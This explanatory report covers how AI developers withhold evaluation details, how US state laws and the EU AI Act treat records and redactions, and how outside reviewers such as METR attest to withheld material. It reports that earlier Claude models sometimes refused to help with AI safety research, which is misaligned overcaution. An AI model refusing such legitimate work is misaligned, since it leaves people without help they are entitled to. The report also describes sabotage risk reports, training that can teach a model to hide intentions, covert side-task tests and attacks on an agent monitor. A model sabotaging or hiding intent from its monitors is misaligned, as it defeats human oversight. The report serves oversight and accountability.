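Lost files and unread emails are weaker excuses for a large AI developer than for these researchers, because it has staff who can keep records and answer requests. Unlike most academics, however, it also has commercial secrets to protect and may face lawsuits over what it reveals. The data studies are most relevant to a developer that offers details to "qualified researchers" on request. Anyone can test that offer by making a request and publishing the answer, but this doesn't establish whether a claimed information hazard is real.

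### AlphaFold 3

In May 2024, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, an AI system that predicts how proteins bind to one another and to other molecules, such as DNA and drugs. Google DeepMind had developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same parent company. *Nature* published the paper without the system's code, although the journal normally expects researchers to make code available. DeepMind instead supplied pseudocode, a plain description of the program's steps, and a website where scientists could request predictions. The website limited the number of requests per day and did not let users submit drug molecules of their choice, so outsiders could not test some of the paper's most commercially interesting claims.

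Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter objecting that other researchers could not properly check or build on the work. One of the paper's reviewers said publicly that he had asked for the code and had not received it. *Nature* defended its decision in an editorial, explaining that its editors can make exceptions to the code policy and that biosecurity is one of the factors they consider. It also argued that journals should encourage private companies to publish research that might otherwise stay secret.

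Within days of the paper's publication, DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months, and it did so in November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial purposes, and academics could apply for the model's weights, the trained values the code needs to make useful predictions.

The later release casts some doubt on biosecurity as a reason for withholding the code in May, since the code was no less capable in November. Biosecurity may still have been a reason, because DeepMind continued to control who received the weights and may have used the time to assess the risks. The restriction to non-commercial use fits a commercial motive better, since drug companies are not the obvious users to exclude for biosecurity. DeepMind may have had both motives, and the public explanation did not separate them.

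The case also shows that an exception can end. The critics could point to a written policy and one missing component, and within days they had a deadline. Without the exception, DeepMind might have published less, or later. But *Nature* had most of its influence before publication, when it could still have refused the paper, and it granted the exception anyway. For six months, readers could test the headline result only through the developer's own website.

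AlphaFold 3 was easier to check than most AI evaluations. Even without the code, biologists can compare its predicted structures with ones measured in a laboratory. The paper was also detailed enough for other companies and universities to build similar systems within months. Nobody could build a copy of a frontier language model from its model report, and there is no laboratory measurement of how much the model would help an attacker. AI developers also publish most of their model reports on their own websites, where no editor can hold back a result until they supply what is missing.

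## What laws and codes require, and what they let developers withhold

None of the main laws on advanced AI in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union requires developers to publish an evaluation in enough detail for the public to repeat it. Some legislators have asked only for records detailed enough for a regulator or another outside party to repeat the test. The difference matters because most reasons for secrecy are reasons not to publish. An information hazard or a trade secret is a much weaker reason not to keep a record, or not to show it to an official who must keep it confidential.

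Two American bills contained such a record-keeping duty. California's governor vetoed one in 2024, and New York repealed the other about three months after enacting it. Both states' current laws instead require developers to summarize their tests and to explain any redactions.

### Records that a third party could use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. Before releasing such a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill also required the developer to record the tests and results it used, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep those records for as long as the model was available, plus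 five years.

The wording leaves some doubt about what the records had to contain. For the laboratory-protocol test, someone replicating the "testing procedure" would certainly need the prompt template, the settings and the grading instructions. They might not need the original 100 questions, because a new set of similar questions might count as the same procedure. But the bill also required information on the "specific tests", which suggests that the questions belonged in the records. Developers had to record this information only "as and when reasonably possible", so a company could have argued that some details were impractical to capture.

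SB 1047 required developers to publish an auditor's report and their safety and security protocol, which is a plan for managing the model's risks, but let them redact both. It did not require them to publish the test records or show them to any third party who asked. It also did not give third parties access to the model, so someone who obtained the records might still have been unable to rerun the test. The bill therefore provided less than the blogger thezvi described in *Guide to SB 1047*, which said that "we also get to examine and replicate the safety test results".

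From 2026, developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, including with the record-keeping duty, and to give the auditor any unredacted material the audit required. The auditor could have objected that the records lacked the detail needed to repeat a test, but would not have had to repeat the test. The state's attorney general could also have requested unredacted copies of the protocol and the audit report.

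Developers could redact the public versions only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. They did not have to explain their redactions. The bill relied on people who could see the withheld material, so the public had less need for an explanation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he mainly criticised its focus on the largest and most expensive models, not its rules on test records.

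New York's legislature then used almost the same words. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a copy of the law from an online archive of AI legislation, gives the text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Developers had to keep, again for the life of the model plus five years, information on their tests and results that would let third parties replicate the testing procedure.

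New York's version had weaker checks than California's and did not require an annual audit. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could see the safety protocol, redacted only where federal law required it, but they had no express right to see the test records. A prosecutor might have obtained those records in a lawsuit, but otherwise a developer could have kept poor records for years without anyone outside noticing.

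### What New York took out

Hochul had signed the Act on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the amended version, which closely follows California's newer law, SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* identifies the amending bill as S8828. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* treats S8828 and its Assembly counterpart, A9449, as one set of amendments.

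The Assembly bill, published as the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and replaces it. The new article contains no duty to keep test records and does not mention replication. The original requirement that third parties be able to repeat the tests will therefore not be part of the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

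A developer can keep a complete file on a biological test without publishing any of it, so secrecy is a poor argument for dropping the record-keeping duty. A better argument is that the duty takes staff time and creates documents that opponents could use against the company in court. A detailed file could also be stolen, although a developer that wants to run the same test on its next model has to store most of the material anyway. None of these objections seems strong enough to let a company cite a safety test without recording how it ran the test.

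New York could restore part of the duty without new legislation. The amended Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to implement it, and lets that office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples include information about serious incidents and developers' risk frameworks but not test records, though the list is not exhaustive.

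### Summaries in place of records

SB 53 came out of the failure of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. He then asked a group of experts to report on policy for advanced AI. The California State Senate presents SB 53 as a way to turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the text Newsom signed.

The law's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A model report that contains this information satisfies the requirement. New York's amended Act requires the same summaries.

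Suppose a company with the laboratory-protocol test writes in its model report: "We tested whether the model can find errors in laboratory protocols. It scored 62%, below our threshold for concern." This appears to summarise an assessment and its result, but it omits the number of questions, the prompts, the grader and the model version, so nobody could repeat the test or judge whether the 62% is reliable. It is unclear whether a court would accept such a short summary, but neither law sets a minimum level of detail.

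The company in this example also doesn't have to explain why it left the detail out of its summary, because the duty to give reasons applies when a developer redacts information from a document it publishes under the law. A developer that cuts two paragraphs from a detailed draft must justify the cut, but it could have written two vague sentences from the start without giving a reason. On this reading, the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to ask for shorter summaries.

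Readers might learn a little more from the framework. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they define and assess their risk thresholds, whereas California requires them to describe only their approach. Both laws also require developers to explain how they take account of recognised standards and best practices. If a reporting standard such as STREAM became an industry norm, a developer would have to address it in its framework. But a framework covers a company's models in general, so it may omit the settings of a particular test.

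### The duty to explain a redaction

When a developer does redact something, California, New York and Illinois apply practically identical rules. A redaction must be necessary for one of these purposes:

- protecting the developer's trade secrets
- protecting the developer's cybersecurity
- protecting public safety
- protecting the national security of the United States
- complying with federal or state law

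The developer then has to describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published document, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

This explanation clause is better than the one in the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which did not limit the acceptable reasons. Readers should be able to learn what kind of information is missing and what purpose its removal serves. Because the rule refers to the character and justification of "the redaction", a developer would find it hard to defend using one stock sentence for many unrelated omissions.

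The list also leaves out some common reasons for secrecy. It does not mention contamination, so a developer that wants to redact the questions in a held-out test needs another ground, probably trade secrets. That may work for a test the developer wrote itself. It is harder to justify for a licensed test, because the rule protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets", and the secret may belong to the test maker. A confidentiality contract is not a ground for redaction either. Privacy is a ground only where a law requires it, although New York's original Act had allowed redactions to protect employees and customers. The list also omits cost, random variation and the retirement of a model.

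These gaps make little difference for now, because developers can leave the test items out of a summary. They would matter if a state required detailed test reports. Legislators would then have to decide whether held-out tests deserve their own protection.

The explanation can be incomplete, because developers have to describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify" it. Some limit of this kind is sensible, since fully explaining why certain questions are dangerous could point readers to the dangerous knowledge. But a company can also use the limit to argue that it cannot safely say more than "removed for public safety". The rule does not require anyone to review that claim when the document is published, and it gives no official a routine right to see the unredacted version.

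SB 53's duty to keep the unredacted information helps if a dispute arises later, but it is narrower than the record-keeping duty in SB 1047. The developer has to keep only what it removed from a published document, which may be a few lines. A company that sold a model for three years would have had to keep its test records for eight years under SB 1047, but has to keep the redacted text for only five under SB 53. If the model stays in use for longer than that, the developer may delete the text while people still rely on the claim.

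Developers take some legal risk if they give a false reason. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company says it is hiding a test result "for public safety" but is really hiding it because it contradicts the company's claim that the model is safe. An attorney general could argue that the explanation misled the public about the risk. The case would be weaker if the company had hidden an ordinary setting out of habit, because a wrong reason for hiding it might not be material.

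An attorney general would also need a reason to suspect the company, and a penalty deters little when violations are rarely discovered. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, and the public cannot sue under the Act.

State officials receive some information that the public does not. In California, New York and Illinois, large developers must, by default every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. Officials keep these reports confidential. But the reports are also summaries, so a regulator could not repeat an evaluation from them.

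### Auditors in Illinois and California

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the part of the law that includes the duties on summaries, redactions and misleading statements, so the audit's scope includes whether a redaction was necessary and whether the developer described it properly.

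The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, so it has little justification for withholding a document as too secret.

An auditor could find a company fully compliant even if its records would not allow anyone to repeat a test, because Illinois, like California, requires only summaries of assessments and results. The ban on misleading statements may lead some auditors to look further. To decide whether "below our threshold for concern" is misleading, an auditor would probably want to see how the developer scored the test answers. But the law requires the auditor to describe only whether the company has "substantially complied", and auditors may disagree about how much testing evidence they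 need to judge that.

Illinois also requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would help researchers collect and compare developers' figures, but it adds no information about how developers produced them.

State officials see less than the auditor does. The company has to publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. It may still make the permitted redactions when the attorney general or the state's emergency management agency asks for the report. However, another provision exempts any unredacted report they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently thought that officials might obtain one. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the unredacted report on request. In Illinois, the auditor is the only outsider with a clear right to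 the withheld material. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

California took a voluntary approach in September 2026. SB 813, as reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria, by 2028, for "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also create a procedure for suspending or removing an organisation, for instance over material misrepresentations in its audit reports. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

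SB 813 does not require developers to hire one of these organisations, but it gives them a modest incentive to do so. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the identified standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company that withholds an evaluation could use a designated organisation to support its explanation, and readers would know that the organisation had met public criteria.

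The verification organisations must report every year on their standards and methods. They may redact these reports on almost the same grounds as developers, as long as they describe and justify what they remove. A developer could therefore withhold part of a test while the organisation that checked it withholds part of its method. Some of this may be unavoidable, since a detailed account of how an auditor examined a biological test might reveal the test. But readers have little reason to trust the verdict of an organisation that hides most of its method.

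### The European Union

The EU AI Act gives the regulator much stronger rights than any of the American laws do, but it gives the public fewer rights. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious harm on a large scale. These developers must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. The article does not mention reproducibility, though a second team can follow a standardised protocol more easily than a private one.

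The documentation that Annex XI requires for models with systemic risk includes a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, with the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. The developer must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A good description might let officials build a comparable test. The annex does not expressly require the original questions, the code or the raw outputs, but the Commission can request further information it needs to assess compliance.

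A developer cannot refuse to answer officials on the grounds that the answer contains trade secrets, because the Act requires officials to keep those secrets confidential. The public has no right to the documentation, and the Act does not require developers of these models to publish their evaluations, so a company can withhold all of its tests from the public without giving a reason.

Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, if the documents are not enough to assess compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A third party in California would have learned from replication-grade records how the developer ran a test, but the Commission can also get access to the model. It could rerun the developer's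 test if it had the test's components, or run a different test. It does not have to do either before a company releases a model.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information in answer to a request. After only two months of enforcement, it is still uncertain how much detail the Commission will require in a description of an evaluation.

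Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its voluntary Code of Practice, which Meta declined to do when the code appeared in July 2025. The appendix on model evaluations in the code's Safety and Security chapter asks for high scientific and technical rigour, including reproducibility. A developer can demonstrate reproducibility through, for example, a successful rerun by an independent party, peer review, or a secure transfer of evaluation data, code and documentation to the AI Office. Public release is not necessary. Peer review is the weakest evidence of these, because a reviewer can approve a method without running it.

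Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model, which must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Five samples are far too few to recalculate a score, but they may show that the questions were trivial or that the model was refusing instead of failing. Signatories may redact the report they send to the office only where national security law requires it, so an information hazard or a trade secret is not a sufficient reason.

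The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary of the report, and only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike the American laws, the Code does not make them describe and justify each removal. A reader of a European summary may therefore know less about what is missing than a reader of a Californian one, even though the European regulator knows far more.

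The Code does have a narrow explanation clause on another matter, outside evaluation. Signatories normally have to let independent outside evaluators assess a model. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none, but they must justify the exception to the AI Office. A claim of a failed search is easy to check because the developer can show when and where it advertised.

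### The texts compared

In the table, "Repeatable by the public" means that the law or code requires developers to publish enough for anyone to repeat an evaluation. "Repeatable by a regulator or auditor" shows whether officials or independent checkers could repeat one with the material that the law or code makes available to them.

| Law or code | Repeatable by the public? | Repeatable by a regulator or auditor? | What the public may not see | Must the developer explain this to the public? | Who can check the withheld material? |
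|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | No | Records had to allow it, but access to the model was not guaranteed | All test records; parts of the safety protocol and audit report | No | An annual auditor; the attorney general for the protocol and audit report |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | No | Records had to allow it, but officials had no express right to see them | All test records; parts of the safety protocol | No | State officials, for the protocol only |
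| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from 1 January 2027) | No | Not required | Anything beyond a summary; redacted parts of published documents | Only redactions | Nobody routinely |
| California SB 53 | No | Not required | Same as New York's amended Act | Only redactions | Nobody routinely |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | No | Not required | Same as New York's amended Act, plus parts of the audit report | Only redactions | An annual auditor; officials may receive only a redacted audit report |
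| EU AI Act | No | Possibly, since the Commission can demand documentation and test the model itself | All evaluation documentation | No | The Commission and experts it appoints |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | No | Yes, evaluations must be reproducible, though not necessarily by the AI Office | Anything beyond a summary, and sometimes the summary too | No | The AI Office and, in most cases, independent evaluators |

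## Confirmation by an independent party who sees the withheld material

Even where no law gives an outsider the right to see what a developer withholds, the developer can show it to someone voluntarily and publish that person's conclusion in an attestation. Suppose the company with the laboratory-protocol test keeps its 100 questions secret because some concern dangerous pathogens. An attestation could work like this:

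1. The company chooses a reviewer, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, and the two sign a confidentiality agreement.
2. The company hands over the questions, the answer key and the stored replies, along with the part of the model report that describes them.
3. The reviewer compares the material with the description and asks staff about anything unclear.
4. The reviewer signs a statement that confirms, or declines to confirm, a specific claim.
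5. The company checks the statement for secrets, and one of them publishes it.

An independent review can fail in several ways. The company may choose a reviewer who is unlikely to object, or hand over only the better questions. The reviewer may lack the time or knowledge to notice a problem, or may sign something as vague as "we reviewed the evaluation and support its conclusions". If the company can block publication, the public may see only favourable statements. Readers therefore need to know what the reviewer received, what the company refused to provide and who controlled the final text.

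### Three claims a reviewer can confirm

**The reviewer can confirm that the withheld text matches its description.** In the protocol test, the reviewer would count the questions, check that they are about laboratory errors and see whether the blacked-out sample is typical. This may take only a day or two. But a test with an accurate description would pass even if half its answer key were wrong.

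To confirm that **the redaction was justified**, the reviewer has to judge what harm publication would do and whether the company could have withheld less. This requires knowledge of biosecurity if the material is an information hazard, or of the industry if it is a trade secret. Confirmation gives honest developers a way to prove their reason for withholding the material, which they lacked in the worked example of false excuses. It does not show whether the 62% score is right.

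A reviewer can recalculate the score from the stored replies and may find marking errors. But the reviewer can't tell from the replies whether the model produced them under the stated settings, or whether the company picked its most convenient run. To confirm that the result is correct, the reviewer has to rerun the test on the same model version, which requires technical access to the model in addition to the documents.

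Readers can easily mistake the statement "An independent institute has reviewed this test" for confirmation of the result, when the institute may only have checked that the questions exist.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues made attestation part of their STREAM standard, which they published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has two purposes: to help developers present the results of chemical and biological tests clearly, and to help outsiders see whether a model report contains enough detail to assess how rigorous those tests were. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

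| Group | Criteria | What the model report should tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat the test concerns, the scores that would count as evidence of danger or safety, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, how people or a model marked the answers, and how far graders agreed |
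| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and limits used to get the model's best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, the expected near-term improvement, how long staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

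Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so they would not all apply to the protocol test. Because the test has an automated grader, 23 would apply if the company also tested people, and 22 if it did not.

A report earns 1, 0.5 or 0 points on each criterion, and needs all of the specified minimum information to earn the half point. Information published elsewhere doesn't count. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. To check that graders would agree, they had five people score two recent model reports using a near-final draft of the criteria, then clarified the wording. The scorecard they print is a made-up example.

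A developer loses no points for omitting sensitive information if its model report confirms that it gave that specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a relevant attestation. This rule is stricter than the 2023 transparency index, under which giving a reason could be enough on its own. It also covers trade secrets, since the standard does not ask developers to publish anything they believe would reveal proprietary methods.

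However, the rule does not specify what the third party must attest to. McCaslin and colleagues want the third party to attest that the work to get a model's best performance was rigorous. For methods that could help attackers get past safeguards, they ask only, in a footnote, that the developer share them with at least one third party. A developer could therefore meet the rule on some points with a third party's statement that the material matches its description, and readers might take that statement as support for the score.

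The rule for missing human baselines is more precise. A baseline shows how well people, often experts, do on the same test, so readers can tell whether a score of 60% is alarming. A developer without one has to explain why a comparison with people was not feasible, which can be because of cost, legal limits or safety risks, or why it would not be informative, which may be the case if weaker models already do much better than experts. For full credit, the developer has to support the reason, for example with a rough estimate of the cost. In one of the standard's model answers, a company explains that export controls would require a special approval taking 6 to 12 months for each technical area.

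Under a separate criterion, the developer has to offer another way to interpret the score. It could ask a panel of experts in advance which scores would worry them. A company with a weaker model could show that a more capable model scores higher. McCaslin and colleagues warn that repeated comparisons with other models can hide a dangerous absolute level of capability, because each new model looks only slightly better than the last. The explanation and the alternative earn separate points, so a developer that only explains cannot get full marks. The 2023 index did not distinguish between the two.

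### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The most detailed recent reviews of withheld material concern risk reports, in which a developer combines many evaluations into an argument about how dangerous its models are. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act against the company's intentions and contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic redacted parts of the public version and gave METR the full text.

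In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers applied four tests to the redactions:

- **Scope:** what kind of information is missing, and how much?
- **Justification:** do the publicly stated reasons hold up?
- **Balance:** do the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing?
- **Materiality:** does anything missing bear on the reviewers' own disagreements with the report?

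METR found that the redactions were small, accurately marked and justified on balance. They mostly concerned how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence that its newer models were not dramatically more capable than earlier ones, and Anthropic added some of this to the public version.

METR therefore confirmed that the redactions matched their labels and were justified, but it did not confirm every result. It could not directly verify the hidden estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into the models.

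METR found at least one error by asking questions, and would have missed it by only comparing texts. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions behind the argument, including that training had not rewarded or punished the model's written step-by-step reasoning. Rewarding or punishing that reasoning can teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first replied that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

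METR also tried to check Anthropic's checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account did not substantially contradict the company's. The public cannot read the answers, so it has to rely on METR's account of them.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the five redactions in Anthropic's next report on sabotage risk, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted those labels, though one of the passages contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. The other redaction was "for public safety reasons", and METR thought the label should also have mentioned the company's operational security. It judged that publishing the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without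 adding much to public knowledge of the risk, but that some information in one passage could have been published with little downside. These specific judgements are more useful than a general approval because they show readers that METR considered each redaction.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but found several of the supporting arguments weak. For example, Anthropic relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had at first thought this likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

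METR (2026) published two reviews because Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of the first. The revisions resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. METR advises readers to use its review of the original version, which shows what the reviewers found before Anthropic made corrections.

### Information left out without a mark

METR's verdict covered only the marked redactions. Anthropic had also privately given METR information that does not appear in the risk report, and METR did not assess whether the company should have included it. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems, and that the model probably performs worse than reported. METR made this public and became slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

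The American state laws that make developers explain their redactions have the same gap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the section had no specific redactions, so a reviewer attesting only to redactions would have had nothing to confirm. Yet the reviewers used non-public evidence, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from the previous review.

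Reviewers can also withhold information themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot in which companies gave METR information for a joint assessment. METR acknowledges that it removed several details supporting its main claims without marking every removal or mentioning it in its summary of redactions. It also offered companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without the public finding out. If so, readers could not tell whether an absent company had never joined or had withdrawn because it disliked the findings.

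### Tests by government institutes

McCaslin and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive details with government AI institutes. These institutes are well placed to receive classified material, which a nonprofit may have no right to see. They also run their own tests on developers' models. According to a passage METR quotes from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

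An institute's own test of a model provides independent evidence about that model. The results can contradict a developer's claim even if the institute has no access to the developer's files. But they don't confirm a withheld evaluation unless the institute also sees that evaluation. A developer should therefore say whether an institute examined the developer's evaluation, ran its own, or did both.

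### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators work alongside staff and can look for relevant evidence themselves, so they depend less on what the company chooses to send them.

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information, and the company can require only redactions, which the evaluators may publicly dispute. METR is at the highest level, which adds access similar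 to an employee's.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. METR will search for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards. The published terms of four of the arrangements differ considerably:

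| Evaluator and company | Task and access | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Access roughly equal to that of internal risk teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto over findings; the company can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Needs the company's approval |
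| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | The company may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of the company's alignment evaluations | Cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |

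The blogger thezvi welcomes the work at OpenAI but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The company presents these projects as a first phase and plans a longer project with Transluce in 2027, so access may improve.

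Transluce's project comes closest to an attestation about evaluations, because it examines whether the company's tests are good and cover enough. But it may not help the readers who most need an attestation, because Transluce cannot tell them about the models they have no other way to learn about.

Embedded evaluators can also run experiments. METR (2026) reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Reading a description of the system might not have revealed them.

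### Whether readers can trust the reviewer

A developer normally chooses its reviewer, may pay it, and can refuse to invite it back. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will fund evaluation work by the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

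Nonprofits can use their own money, and Anthropic is discussing such projects, but somebody still has to provide that money. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says that the field needs a viable business model. Even reviewers with independent funding need to stay on good terms with the company. METR admits that, for this reason, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions in its Frontier Risk Report and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim. A regulator could reduce this pressure by appointing reviewers or by paying them from a levy on all developers.

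At a minimum, readers should know about these ties. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every report on an audit disclose six things:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the findings will go out of date
- how they did it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how they were chosen and paid
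- who reviewed their work, and how readers can ask for corrections

Auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Auditors worried about privacy can describe their backgrounds anonymously or as a group.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 2 points for a comprehensive account, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. Only three reports, all by developers, included anything about selection and pay. METR's three reports in the sample did not mention it, nor did the safety institutes' reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These scores measure disclosure, so they do not show that the reviewers were biased. They predate METR's risk-report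 reviews, which describe its access and dealings with Anthropic in much more detail.

Their scoring also has an explanation clause. A report can earn the full 2 points by disclosing that it had no independent review and justifying why. This is easier to defend than the clause in the 2023 transparency index, because readers still learn whether there was a review.

Another common objection is that review periods are too short. METR received the Opus 4.6 report on 11 February 2026 and sent a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March, and METR updated its review by the next day. The model was already in public use, so the review could not have delayed its release. The earlier pilot took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October 2025.

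The time a reviewer needs depends on the claim. Two weeks is plenty to check that 100 questions match their description, and may be enough to judge five redactions. It is probably too little to judge every experiment behind a long argument about catastrophic risk. A reviewer short of time can sign a narrower statement and list what it did not examine. A developer that wants to cite an attestation at launch can share its test before the final model is ready, so that the reviewer has only the results to check in the last few days.

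**Confidentiality terms** can prevent a reviewer from telling readers what matters most. Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's Opus 4.6 review but did not use it. The only redaction was METR's rewording of one minor point, but readers would not normally hear about a review that a company had suppressed. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because no developer would show its test to a reviewer who might publish it. METR considered checks for leaks reasonable but wanted future agreements to drop the general veto, as its October 2026 agreement with Anthropic does. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the two sides agreed in advance which categories of information could be redacted.

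OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is more restrictive about interviews. According to thezvi, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but an employee's warning could still go unpublished.

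Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC reports that OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. That would help only if employees trusted the company not to punish them for what they said.

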